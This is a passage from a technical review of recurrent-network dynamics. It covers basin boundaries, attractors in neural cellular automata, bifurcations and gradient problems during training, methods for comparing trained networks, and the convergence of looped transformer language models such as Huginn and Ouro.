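A state on the boundary never reaches an attractor. It stays in a bounded region where ψ is finite, so ψ cannot keep growing along its path and must be zero throughout. For dx/dt = x − x³, which has stable fixed points at 1 and −1, the solution with μ = 1 is ψ = x/√|1 − x²|. It is zero at the boundary, x = 0, and infinite at the two attractors.

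Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation at sampled states. A function that is zero everywhere would also satisfy the equation, so Dabholkar and Barak divide this error by the error they get after pairing the left side at one state with the right side at another. The learned function can still be zero throughout a basin. To counter this, they add a term that pushes its average value towards zero while keeping its variance large. When there are several boundaries, the function may also capture only one of them, so they train several functions on samples around boundary points already found by bisection.

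They tested the method on gated networks with two and three units, an 11-dimensional model of gut bacteria and a 64-unit plain network that stores one bit. For the 64-unit network, they drew random curves between the two memories and ran the network from 100 points on each curve to find where it crossed the basin boundary. The zeros of the learned function agreed closely with these crossings. They also used the function to find the smallest push that would flip the memory, which was smaller than the push needed straight towards the other memory.

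Dabholkar and Barak acknowledge that no theorem connects the training error to the error in the boundary's position. The method also needs the network's full equations. In these applications, the search for the boundary starts from attractors the analyst already knows, so it does not rule out others. A smooth learned function also cannot reproduce a fractal boundary at every scale.

### Cellular automata that do not come to rest

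A correct and apparently steady output can hide both ongoing motion and a second attractor. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which one small network updates every cell from its neighbours' values. A well-known example grows an image of a green gecko from a seed and repairs it after damage. Researchers often assume that such a system ends at a fixed point. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, trained three versions that differed only in their random seed, removed the usual randomness from the updates and analysed the full state of 25,600 numbers.

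All three versions maintained the gecko, but none came to rest. In version 1, the state circled within a region about 0.016 wide, with one dominant frequency and a largest exponent of 0.0. The other two moved in more complex ways. Version 2 had four independent frequencies and a largest exponent of −0.005, while version 3 had three and a largest exponent of −0.009. Kvalsund and Stovold interpret version 1 as periodic and the other two as quasi-periodic, and attribute the lack of zero exponents in those two to numerical error.

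The evidence against chaos is fairly good, but these finer labels are less certain. The automaton updates in discrete steps, so a true cycle would have a negative exponent, and the zero in version 1 fits quasi-periodic motion better. For versions 2 and 3, a long cycle that closes after a whole number of steps would explain the negative exponents without any numerical error. A slow decline to rest is unlikely, because at −0.005 per step deviations would shrink by a factor of e every 200 steps, yet the size of the motion showed no downward trend over 60,000 steps. The method is also imprecise. On the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic example, it gave 1.005 for an exponent whose accepted value is 0.906.

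Kvalsund and Stovold also disturbed versions 1 and 3. After small random disturbances, the state returned to its original motion. After they erased circular areas of the image, the gecko always grew back and every run looked fully recovered in the images, but in some runs the state had settled into a different motion. In version 1, the new motion's average position was 0.6 from that of the original, compared with 0.0009 for a run that returned to the original motion. In version 3, the distances were 1.7 and 0.004.

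Kvalsund and Stovold leave open whether the second motion is a separate attractor. They followed the disturbed runs for 1,500 steps. The second exponent of version 1 is −0.002, so about 5 per cent of a deviation would remain at the end of those runs, and longer runs are needed to exclude a slow return. The measured decay rates are faster in version 3, which makes a second attractor more plausible there.

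### What random starts can establish

Usually an analyst cannot enumerate the attractors and has to run the network from many starting states. Suppose that 1,000 independent random starts all end in attractors that the analyst already knew. If unseen attractors had basins that together held a share p of the starting distribution, the chance of missing them every time would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent at

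p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

With 95 per cent confidence, the unseen basins hold less than about 0.3 per cent of the distribution from which the starts were sampled. For n starts the limit is close to 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million runs.

Sometimes new attractors keep appearing as more starting states are tried. Good and Turing's method estimates the share of further starts that would reach an unseen attractor by dividing the number of attractors reached exactly once by the number of starts so far. If 1,000 starts reach 12 attractors only once each, about 1.2 per cent of further starts should reach a new one.

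Both calculations assume that the analyst identifies the end of every run correctly. A run that stops in a slow region can be mistaken for a new attractor, and two attractors with the same output can be mistaken for one, as may have happened with the gecko. The starts must also come from one distribution and run on the same system. Hannagan's 3,456 extra runs on the Continuous Thought Machine revealed no second basin, which would give an upper limit of about 0.09 per cent if the starts were independent. But those runs covered many images and ticks, each with its own frozen map, so the limit applies to the average over all the maps, and a single map could still have a large second basin.

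A basin can be wide even if only a small share of the starts fall in it. In a network with 100 units, a region that spans 90 per cent of each unit's range fills 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the total volume, or about 0.003 per cent. A thousand uniform starts would have less than a 3 per cent chance of hitting it even once.

The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the starts were sampled. In the one-unit network with w = 2 and a bias of 0.5, the boundary between the two memories is at −0.585. A million starts drawn between −0.5 and 0.5 would all end in the upper memory, and the formula would put the share of starts that end elsewhere at no more than three in a million. That limit is correct for starts in that range, but if starts are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about 21 per cent of them end in the lower memory. For a network in use, the relevant distribution covers the states that its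 inputs, faults and users can produce, and the analyst has to justify the choice of distribution separately from the count.

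## Predicting which dynamics training will produce

Before training, an analyst knows only the architecture, the task and the training data. Some architectures rule out multiple attractors. A contracting network, for example, has one stable response to each input sequence, whatever data it is trained on. Some tasks require multiple attractors, since a network that must hold three bits for any length of time without input needs at least eight stable responses to zero input. In most cases, neither the architecture nor the task determines whether attractors will form. Because training sequences are finite, a network can solve the task with slow transients instead of attractors, and the solution it reaches depends on its starting weights and the path training takes from them.

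### Crossing a bifurcation during training

Gradient descent changes the weights in small updates, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss, a measure of error on the training data. A small update can still change the network's long-run behaviour completely. Suppose one update raises the self-weight of the one-unit network from 0.99 to 1.01, with no bias, and the state starts at 0.17. After 20 time steps, the state is 0.12 with the old weight and 0.17 with the new one. After 1,000 time steps, it is within 0.00001 of zero with the old weight and still 0.17 with the new one. The update has created two permanent memories, but the loss on 20-step sequences would change little.

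The loss can jump at a fold. For example, suppose a network has its self-weight fixed at 2 and starts every run at −0.958, and training adjusts only the bias b to make the state settle at −0.6. Raising b from 0 moves the lower memory towards this target. But that memory vanishes at −0.707, when b reaches 0.533, and the state then settles at 0.987 instead. No bias makes the state settle between −0.707 and 0.987, so training cannot reach the target.

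Training also becomes unstable near the threshold. A small change in b moves the settled state h* by

(1 − h*²) / (1 − 2(1 − h*²))

times that change. This factor is 0.1 at b = 0 but about 29 when b is 0.0001 below the threshold. If the loss is the squared error and the learning rate is 0.01, the next step takes b to about 0.6, and the loss rises from 0.013 to 2.5. Because tanh is nearly flat around the new state, the gradient is now small, and training needs about 80 steps to bring b back below the threshold, where it can overshoot again. Training the self-weight as well would remove the obstacle, since −0.6 can be a stable fixed point for self-weights below about 1.56.

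Eisenmann and colleagues credit Kenji Doya with first pointing out, in 1992, that a single-unit network can suffer both the sudden jump in loss and the unreachable target. They report that, among later studies, one found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance, while Rehmer and Kroll observed large gradients at bifurcation boundaries. These findings need not conflict, because a bifurcation affects the loss only if the training runs visit the affected region. If every run of the one-unit network starts in the upper memory, the loss changes smoothly as the lower one disappears.

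Eisenmann and colleagues prove that certain bifurcations make the gradient explode in one family of piecewise-linear networks. In these networks, a fixed point can move to infinity as an eigenvalue approaches 1. For example, the rule z(t+1) = λz(t) + 1 has its fixed point at 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9 and 100 for λ = 0.99. Between these values, the derivative of the fixed point's position with respect to λ rises from 100 to 10,000. The theorem covers both fixed points and cycles in networks of any size.

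A second theorem states that the gradient vanishes when a stable fixed point or cycle collides with the border between two linear regions. This cannot hold for every parameter. The one-unit rule z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) − 2max(z(t), 0) + b has a stable fixed point at 2b when the bias b is negative. The point reaches the border and loses stability when b reaches 0. Until then, it moves by twice any change in b, so the gradient with respect to b does not vanish.

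Eisenmann and colleagues also used SCYFI to follow their rodent-neuron network during training. The loss jumped steeply several times. Shortly before one jump, the network was already producing realistic voltages. Then a fixed point or cycle moved off to infinity, and the network's output diverged with it.

Generalised teacher forcing can prevent such divergence. At each training step, it replaces the network's state with a mixture of that state and one inferred from the data, giving the inferred state weight α. This multiplies every Jacobian by 1 − α. If the norms of the network's two weight matrices add up to r > 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 makes the forced system contract, so gradients cannot explode. For r = 1.25, α must exceed 0.2. This guarantee applies only during forcing, so a free-running network with the same weights may still diverge.

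### Why gradients vanish or explode

Training also has difficulties far from any bifurcation. Backpropagation through time, the usual way to compute the gradient, adds up the effects that a weight has on the error at step t through every earlier step r. Each term contains the product

J(t) J(t−1) … J(r+1),

where J(k) is the Jacobian of the update at step k. The growth rate of this same product defines the largest Lyapunov exponent.

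If each step shrinks the distance between states to at most 0.9 times its previous value, the product over 100 steps is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The terms of the gradient shrink at least geometrically, so their sum stays bounded, but events 100 steps back have almost no influence on it. In a chaotic network with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1 per step, the product grows to about 22,000 over 100 steps and 500 million over 200.

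*On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) proves this link between a network's dynamics and its gradients for plain networks, LSTMs, GRUs and piecewise-linear networks. If the state converges to a stable fixed point or cycle, the gradient stays bounded as runs get longer. If the network has a chaotic attractor, the gradient diverges for almost every starting state in its basin. A network that reproduces a chaotic system must be chaotic itself, so none of these architectures can avoid diverging gradients when learning one.

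Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi showed in 1994 that storing a bit robustly creates the opposite problem. To resist noise, the network's dynamics must contract around each memory, and this contraction makes the gradient vanish. In the one-unit network with a self-weight of 2 and no bias, the derivative of the state after 20 steps with respect to the starting state is about 10⁻¹² from a start of 0.1. From a start of exactly 0, on the basin boundary, it is 2²⁰, or about a million. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no information about which inputs should set the bit, except in a narrow zone around the boundary, where the gradient is far too large.

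Gates can delay the vanishing of gradients without changing the attractors. In the gated unit of Vecoven and colleagues, the parameter c changes only how fast the state updates. With feedback strength a = 2, the derivative at a memory falls over 100 steps to about 10⁻⁷⁸ when c = 0, but only to about 43 per cent of its initial value when c = 0.99. However, the unit then responds to its inputs about a hundred times more slowly.

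Other remedies restrict which attractors training can produce. Some designers force the recurrent weight matrix to be orthogonal, so it preserves lengths. Since tanh brings any two different values closer together, a tanh network with such a matrix can have at most one fixed point under constant input and cannot be chaotic. Mikhaeil and colleagues object that such constraints exclude the multistability and chaos that many scientific models need.

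Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, does not change which attractors are possible, but it does not remove the bifurcations either. In the bias example, clipping the gradient to length 1 would still let the next step cross the threshold. For chaotic data, Mikhaeil and colleagues instead periodically reset the network's state to one inferred from the data, using the Lyapunov exponents to choose the interval. With an exponent of 0.1 and a reset every ten steps, deviations grow only about 2.7-fold between resets. They report that neither simply shortening sequences nor using LSTMs was enough.

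### Do separately trained networks agree?

The strongest evidence that tasks determine dynamics comes from *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019). They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: remembering three bits, producing a sine wave at a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation, with 30 random seeds for each combination.

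They first compared geometry by measuring how well a linear transformation could match the states of two networks given the same inputs. Networks clustered by architecture and activation function on this measure. It was a poor indicator of whether networks functioned alike, since in one comparison an untrained network resembled a trained one more closely than two trained networks resembled each other.

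They then reduced each three-bit network to a graph whose nodes were the fixed points and whose arrows gave the probability of moving from one to another after a small disturbance. These graphs were very similar across architectures, with the eight memories and connecting saddles that Sussillo and Barak had described. The sine-wave networks also matched Sussillo and Barak's, with one unstable fixed point per frequency. On the adding task, all the networks had approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of the fixed points varied with the activation function, and gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1.

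One step in the analysis makes this agreement look stronger than it was. To compare graphs, Maheswaranathan and colleagues needed networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so they discarded any network that did not have the most common number. They discarded less than 10 per cent of the networks, but these were the ones most likely to have solved the task differently.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety, even with two units. Their smallest networks had to move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten time units. Among 10,000 networks that differed only in their initial weights, some had a stable fixed point near the target, others had a limit cycle passing close to it, and a third group passed through the target before settling at zero. All three kinds give the right answer at time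 10 but behave differently afterwards.

The team also trained 400 plain networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three timing and comparison tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and must report which was larger. Some networks held the first value at slow points, others in limit cycles. Both kinds performed well on the training range, but with longer delays and larger pulses the output of a network with limit cycles began to oscillate. For a task of reproducing a time interval, four types of solution accounted for 93 per cent of the networks. Another type never appeared among the 400 plain networks but was the most common among GRUs, so architecture affected how likely each solution was but did not determine which one a network learned.

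Turner and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because they used different tasks. A network that must give a correct output at every step has less freedom than one that answers only at the end. When they tested the task of adding up one of two inputs, they too found only differences of degree. Even so, networks that must give a continuous output can solve the same task in different ways. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes three-bit networks that were trained with a penalty for resembling the standard ones and used oscillations around unstable fixed points instead of the usual cube of stable ones. The cube therefore results partly from a bias in ordinary training, which a change in the training objective can override.

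Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked what makes solutions more or less alike. They trained 3,400 plain tanh networks on four tasks: storing bits, comparing two pulses, producing sine waves and tracking a position. Each condition had 50 networks, all trained to the same error threshold. The team then compared the networks' dynamics, their recurrent weights (after matching the units as well as possible) and the spread of their errors when trials or delays were twice as long as in training.

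| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning means that training changes a network's internal responses, rather than leaving it to rely on its initial random ones. The result for network size holds only if the strength of feature learning stays constant. In ordinary training, wider networks tend to learn fewer features, which can make their dynamics less alike.

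These results indicate whether variation between networks will increase or decrease, but they cannot be used to predict which attractors a new network will have. Similar dynamics also do not guarantee similar behaviour, because stronger feature learning made networks' dynamics more alike on the training task but their errors on longer trials more varied.

### Comparing the dynamics of two networks

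All of these findings depend on what counts as the same dynamics. The standard mathematical answer is topological conjugacy. Networks with update maps F and G are conjugate if some relabelling φ of the states, continuous in both directions, satisfies

φ(F(h)) = G(φ(h))

for every state h. Updating and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then updating. Conjugate networks have matching fixed points, cycles and basins.

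Conjugate systems can converge at different speeds. The rules x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) and x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) are conjugate through the relabelling that keeps the sign of x and raises its absolute value to the power 0.152. Yet a deviation shrinks tenfold in about 3 steps under the first rule and 22 under the second. Systems that are not conjugate can also behave similarly for a while, as one-unit networks with self-weights of 0.99 and 1.01 do almost identically for 20 steps. Two networks with different numbers of units can never be conjugate over their whole state spaces, so an analyst has to compare their attractors or other subsets.

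Nobody can search through all possible relabellings of a large network. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which works from recorded states:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record their states.
2. Join each recorded state to a number of earlier ones, which gives a linear model more to work with.
3. For each network, fit a matrix A that predicts the next joined state from the present one, after reducing both to the same number of dimensions.
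4. Rotate or reflect one matrix to match the other as closely as possible, and take the remaining difference as the distance.

In symbols, the distance is the minimum of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖ over all orthogonal matrices C, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 three-bit networks with different architectures and activation functions. A geometric measure separated the networks by architecture, whereas DSA did not and gave distances close to zero. They also built three systems, one with two stable states, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable fixed point, and chose inputs that made their average trajectories look the same. DSA distinguished the systems using the noise in individual runs.

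*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that a DSA distance, small or large, still proves little about whether two systems are conjugate. The two decay rules above are conjugate, but linear fits to them give 0.5 and 0.9, a distance of 0.4. An analyst who cares about timing might want to see that difference, but it does not mean that the attractors differ. DSA can also fail to distinguish systems that are not conjugate, even with unlimited data. For example, a system that shifts endless sequences of symbols along by one place has two fixed points when the sequences use two symbols and three when they use three, so the two versions are not conjugate. Yet the infinite-dimensional operators that DSA approximates can match perfectly.

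Godara and colleagues propose allowing only those alignments that come from an actual relabelling of states. In tests on variants of the logistic map, their method matched conjugate systems that DSA classified as different. But they gave the method a family of relabellings that contained the right one, and nobody knows such a family in advance for two trained networks.

DSA, like a fixed-point search that starts from recorded states, can miss attractors that the recorded runs never approach. If two networks differ only in such an attractor, the DSA distance between them can be close to zero.

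Huang and colleagues compare dynamics using the average DSA distance between networks, so "more alike" in their table means that the fitted matrices were closer. It does not show that the networks had the same attractors. DSA distances also depend on settings such as the number of earlier states, which they held constant only within each task, so distances from different tasks are not comparable.

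### Reusing an explanation after an update

If a developer retrains a network from new random weights, a fixed-point explanation of the old network is a hypothesis about the new one. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* recommends checking several independent training runs to separate robust features from accidents of one run. In that study, the units responsible for the slow theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the others in most runs, while other features of the solution varied. If 50 independently trained networks all share a feature, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of networks from the same training procedure lack it. This bound no longer applies if the developer changes the architecture, the data or the optimiser.

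Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so more of the explanation may carry over. If the update map at an old fixed point changes by a small vector δ, the fixed point moves by about

(I − J)⁻¹δ,

where J is the Jacobian there. In the one-unit network with a self-weight of 2 and no bias, raising the bias by 0.01 moves a memory by only 0.001. When J has an eigenvalue close to 1, the same change can move the fixed point a long way or destroy it. Eigenvalues near 1 therefore show which parts of an explanation to recheck first. The old fixed points are good starting states for a new search, but the search also has to cover other regions, because fine-tuning can create attractors far from the old ones.

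An unchanged score on the original test set is weak evidence that the dynamics stayed the same. Suppose fine-tuning raises the bias of the one-unit network from 0.5 to 0.6. If the state stays positive in every test run, it settles at 0.989 instead of 0.986, and the score hardly changes. But the old network could store a strong negative pulse indefinitely, and the new one loses it after about a dozen steps. Longer delays and larger inputs, like those Turner and colleagues used, can reveal this kind of change. If the explanation relied on an intervention, such as removing a direction from the state, the analyst should recompute that direction from the new weights and repeat the intervention.

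## Analysing looped language models

A looped language model is a transformer that uses some of its layers more than once. An ordinary transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and sends the vectors once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. In every layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A looped model sends the vectors through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token. It can therefore use more computation for a prediction without more weights, and its user can change the number of loops after training.

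Most looped models have three parts. Opening layers, the prelude, run once and turn the prompt into vectors e. The repeated block then updates a state H,

H(r+1) = F(H(r), e),

and closing layers, the coda, run once and turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. The block receives e again in every loop, a design that engineers call input injection. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters from 2025, has two opening layers, four repeated ones and two closing ones, and starts H from random numbers. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight distinct ones.

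One time step is one pass through the block, and the state contains a vector for every token in the prompt. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also includes in the state the keys and values, which are the vectors attention uses to bring in information from other tokens. The prompt stays the same while the block loops, so F is the same function at every step, and the basic definitions of fixed points and attractors apply.

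A classical recurrent network processes one token per time step, and its state is its only record of the text so far. A looped model instead starts a new run for each token and attends to earlier tokens. If the loop contracts, the effect of the random starting state fades, but the effect of the text does not, because e supplies the text again in every loop. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of looping from methods such as Coconut, which derive the input at the next position from the hidden state at the previous one. These methods carry a state along the sequence, so a fixed point of one token's loop does not describe their long-run behaviour.

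Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the Jacobian of the whole state is block triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of the diagonal blocks, one for each token. If every diagonal block has a spectral radius below 1 at a fixed point, the fixed point is stable for the entire prompt. A disturbance can still grow temporarily as it passes from token to token, just as the triangular matrix with both eigenvalues at 0.5 can double the length of a vector.

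### Three models settle and one drifts

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each prompt contained a problem and its reference solution, so the experiment measured how the state moved while the model read a solution and did not test whether the model could find one.

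| Model | Opening, repeated and closing layers | Loops in training | Input injection | Result over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | yes | settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes | settles |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | yes | settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no | drifts |

For each layer, Blayney and colleagues measured the distance between its output in each loop and its output in loop 128. This distance must be zero at loop 128 even if the model is still drifting, so the evidence of convergence is how early the distance levels off. It levelled off quickly in three models but not in Ouro. Step size is less informative. Ouro's steps also became small, but small steps can add up. For example, if a state moves by 1/r in loop r, its step is below 0.008 at loop 128, yet it moves another 0.69 by loop 256.

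The four models are not directly comparable, because 128 loops is four times the number used in training for Huginn but 32 times for Ouro. Ouro also lacks input injection and normalises its vectors differently. To separate these factors, Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer models with random weights, using five random seeds for each design. Every design was unstable without input injection. Most settled with it, but the one with Ouro's normalisation did not.

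In one of the unstable designs, the state's length kept growing, so each loop's contribution became small by comparison and hardly changed the state's direction. The cosine similarity between successive states, a common measure of stability, was therefore high even though the design was unstable. An analyst who uses cosine similarity also needs to check the state's length.

### A fixed point for every layer

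After a looped model settles, its vectors still change from layer to layer within each loop. Suppose a block has two layers, A(h) = 0.5h + 2 and B(h) = h − 1. One full loop gives B(A(h)) = 0.5h + 1, which has a stable fixed point at 2. At that point, layer A turns 2 into 3, and layer B turns 3 back into 2. The state therefore looks constant when recorded once per loop but alternates between 2 and 3 when recorded after every layer.

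Blayney and colleagues prove that, for a block with any number of layers, if the whole block leaves a state unchanged, then starting the cycle at any other layer also gives a fixed point, usually a different one. All these fixed points have the same stability, because if the block is split into two consecutive parts, A and B, the Jacobian of B followed by A has the same nonzero eigenvalues as that of A followed by B. An analyst therefore needs to compute the eigenvalues at only one point in the block.

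Attention also settles, because a small change in a layer's input between loops changes its attention pattern by at most a constant times that amount. Each layer of a settled model therefore attends to the same tokens in every loop. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention and compared the results with those for a similar ordinary transformer. The average correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. In the first two models, each loop resembles a full pass through an ordinary model in this respect. Huginn settles without resembling its comparison model, so a fixed point does not imply any particular organisation of the layers.

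### What the spectral radii leave out

Input injection helps because it makes the prompt part of the update map, so each prompt can have its own fixed point. Without injection, the prompt enters only through the starting state. If the loop contracted, every prompt of the same length would end in the same state, and the prompt's content would be lost. To preserve that content, the model would need to have several attractors or not settle at all.

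Blayney and colleagues also give a partial explanation in terms of eigenvalues. For models that do not normalise the vectors passed between layers, they write the update as

h(r+1) = A h(r) + B e + R(h(r), e),

where A and B are matrices and R contains everything nonlinear. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so the linear part preserves the old state in full. With injection, a learned matrix combines h and e, and A is the half of it that acts on h. If its entries are random with a standard deviation below 1/√D, where D is the width of the model, the spectral radius of A is below 1 for large D. A standard method, Xavier initialisation, gives about √(2/3), or 0.82.

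After training, the spectral radius of A was 0.24 in Huginn, 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models. The linear carry-over was therefore below 1 in all four models, but this does not guarantee that they settle, because the full Jacobian also contains the derivative of R. For example, the one-dimensional rule h(r+1) = 0.5h(r) + 2 tanh(h(r)) has a linear part of 0.5, but its slope at zero is 2.5, and it has two stable states near ±4. Settling does not require a linear part below 1 either, since h(r+1) = h(r) − 0.5 tanh(h(r)) has a linear part of 1 and settles at zero.

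The value of 0.24 is even less informative for Huginn. Blayney and colleagues point out that the equation above does not describe Huginn, because it normalises its vectors after every layer. The same objection applies to Ouro.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the linear part matters. The team trained small Parcae-style models with A set to a single number between 0.25 and 1. Training used at most 16 loops, and the team then ran the models for up to 128. When A was 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the training depths, while both remained stable when A was 0.25. The experiment tests the effect of A within one architecture, with R learned during training.

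### Orbits and slides

Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who built Huginn, reported in 2025 that the states of some tokens never reach a fixed point. These states either circle ("orbits") or keep moving in one direction ("sliders"). Blayney and colleagues found that, across the GSM8K test set, about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens behaved this way without a system prompt (general instructions placed before the question). With the long system prompt that Geiping's team had used for its plots, which describes a thoughtful assistant, the share rose to 0.14 per cent.

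Each problem contains many tokens, so the share of problems affected is much higher than the share of tokens. With the long prompt, 2.81 per cent of problems had at least one token that did not settle. Padding of the same length produced fewer such tokens, so the content of the text matters as well as its length. Any claim that Huginn converges therefore has to include which prompts were used.

The count also depends on a loose definition of "settled". A token counted as settled if the cosine similarity between its state and its final state was at least 0.95 in 90 per cent of the loops. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so the method classifies smaller orbits as fixed points. Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact percentages vary with such settings, though unsettled tokens were rare under all those they tried. Some of the orbits could also be slow spirals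 towards a fixed point. If a deviation shrinks by 1 per cent per loop, 28 per cent of it remains after 128 loops.

### Equal accuracy, different dynamics

*Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) shows that looped networks with the same architecture and training objective can settle in different ways. The study used small decision networks with a 16-number state, not language models. Each network received evidence for one of two answers and had to report the sign of that evidence, which in some trials disappeared partway through. Kim trained 15 networks, one for each combination of five frequencies of disappearing evidence and three random initialisations. All 15 reached an accuracy of 1.000 on new examples.

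Kim compared the networks' dynamics by following the fixed point for one answer while increasing the evidence for the other. In some networks, the fixed point met a saddle and vanished in a fold, as the negative memory of the one-unit network does at a bias of 0.533. In others, the fixed point remained but became unstable when a complex pair of eigenvalues passed 1 in absolute value (a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation), and the state began to circle. In a third group, the fixed point stayed stable throughout the tested range. Ten networks that differed only in their initialisation were all perfectly accurate, but five had folds, one began to circle, one stayed stable and three had only a single stable state.

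The difference matters for predicting the number of loops. As in the one-unit network, the delay just past a fold is about C/√ε loops, where ε is the excess over the threshold and C depends on derivatives of the update map. The delay therefore exceeds N loops when ε is below C²/N². If problems are spread evenly near the threshold, the share still unfinished after N loops is proportional to 1/N². Doubling the maximum number of loops cuts this share to a quarter, and a problem still unfinished after N loops needs another N on average.

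In seven networks with folds, the measured values of C matched the predictions from the trained weights to within a few per cent. Kim then ran 84,000 problems with a limit at which the formula predicts that 1 per cent will remain unfinished, and between 0.70 and 1.10 per cent did. The circling network did not follow this law. Its fixed point became unstable at an evidence level of 0.0386, but the state stayed nearby until the evidence reached about 0.050. Kim proposes testing the law on large looped models by recording how many loops each problem needs. No one has yet done this, so the results show only that such behaviour can happen in a looped network, and how often it happens in language models is unknown.

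### Uneven convergence across tokens

Even in a model that settles, some tokens take more loops to converge than others. Huang and colleagues counted a token in Huginn as converged once its vector changed by less than 2 per cent per loop for the rest of the run. Some later tokens converged before earlier ones, and the correlation between position and convergence time was only 0.14. Under the stopping rule for contracting networks, a last change of 2 per cent can still leave an error of 18 per cent if the contraction factor is 0.9.

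While earlier tokens are still changing, a later token follows a moving fixed point, as the activations of the Continuous Thought Machine do. Huang and colleagues prove that if the earlier tokens converge and the later token's own update contracts, the later token reaches the same fixed point as it would if the earlier tokens had been in their final states from the beginning.

A looped model normally stores separate keys and values for each token in every loop. If the tokens' states have converged, the model should need only the keys and values from the last loop, which gives a practical test of convergence. Huang and colleagues report that keeping only these barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, whereas the accuracy of Ouro with four loops collapses.

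Training also affects whether a model passes this test. Huang and colleagues trained models with exactly five loops. When the gradient passed through all five, running the model for 64 loops raised its perplexity by more than 25 per cent, and keeping only the last keys and values raised it by 21 per cent. When the gradient passed through only the last two loops, the increases were at most 2 and 3 per cent respectively. In a larger model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained at a fixed number of loops with the full gradient, keeping only the last keys and values reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 50.6 to 21.2 per cent. All these models used input injection, so input injection alone does not ensure convergence.

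### When later loops make answers worse

Running Ouro for more loops than it was trained with makes its answers worse. Yang and colleagues report that its performance on GSM8K after eight loops was 20.47 per cent below its peak. On a fixed set of problems, this means that some answers that were correct at the peak were wrong after eight loops. Ouro writes its solution token by token, so changing the number of loops can change an early token and therefore the rest of the solution. The fall in performance thus does not show that later loops erased a correct answer already held in the state.

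Layer-by-layer readouts can also suggest that the model has lost an answer when it has not. Blayney and colleagues applied Ouro's final readout to its intermediate states on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy rose by the end of a loop, fell in the early layers of the next loop and then rose again. Ouro has no closing layers, so its repeated block must produce a prediction at the end of each loop and convert it back into a workable form at the start of the next. An analyst should therefore compare readouts from the same layer in successive loops.

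To reduce the decline, Yang and colleagues developed a training method called STARS. It varies the number of loops during training and adds a penalty on the spectral radius of the full Jacobian. To save compute, it estimates the radius by applying the Jacobian to vectors instead of computing every entry. With STARS, the decline was smaller, but performance after eight loops was still 8.26 per cent below its peak. The peak itself was 4.01 per cent higher.

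### Damping oscillations

A loop can also circle a fixed point without reaching it. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, observed this in a model that solves puzzles and stops looping when its state has almost stopped changing. They correct it by moving the state only part of the way in each step:

h(r+1) = η F(h(r)) + (1 − η) h(r),

with η between 0 and 1. This leaves every fixed point where it was but changes each eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian to 1 − η(1 − λ). If the real part of every λ is below 1, a small enough η makes the fixed point stable.

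The two-unit network from the first section, which circles zero indefinitely, has eigenvalues 0.9 ± 0.6i. Damping stabilises its fixed point at zero only if η is below 0.54. Convergence is fastest at η = 0.27, which reduces the absolute value of the eigenvalues from 1.08 to 0.986, so a small deviation shrinks tenfold in about 168 steps. Damping cannot stabilise a fixed point with a real eigenvalue above 1, such as one on the boundary between two memories, because the damped eigenvalue is also above 1.

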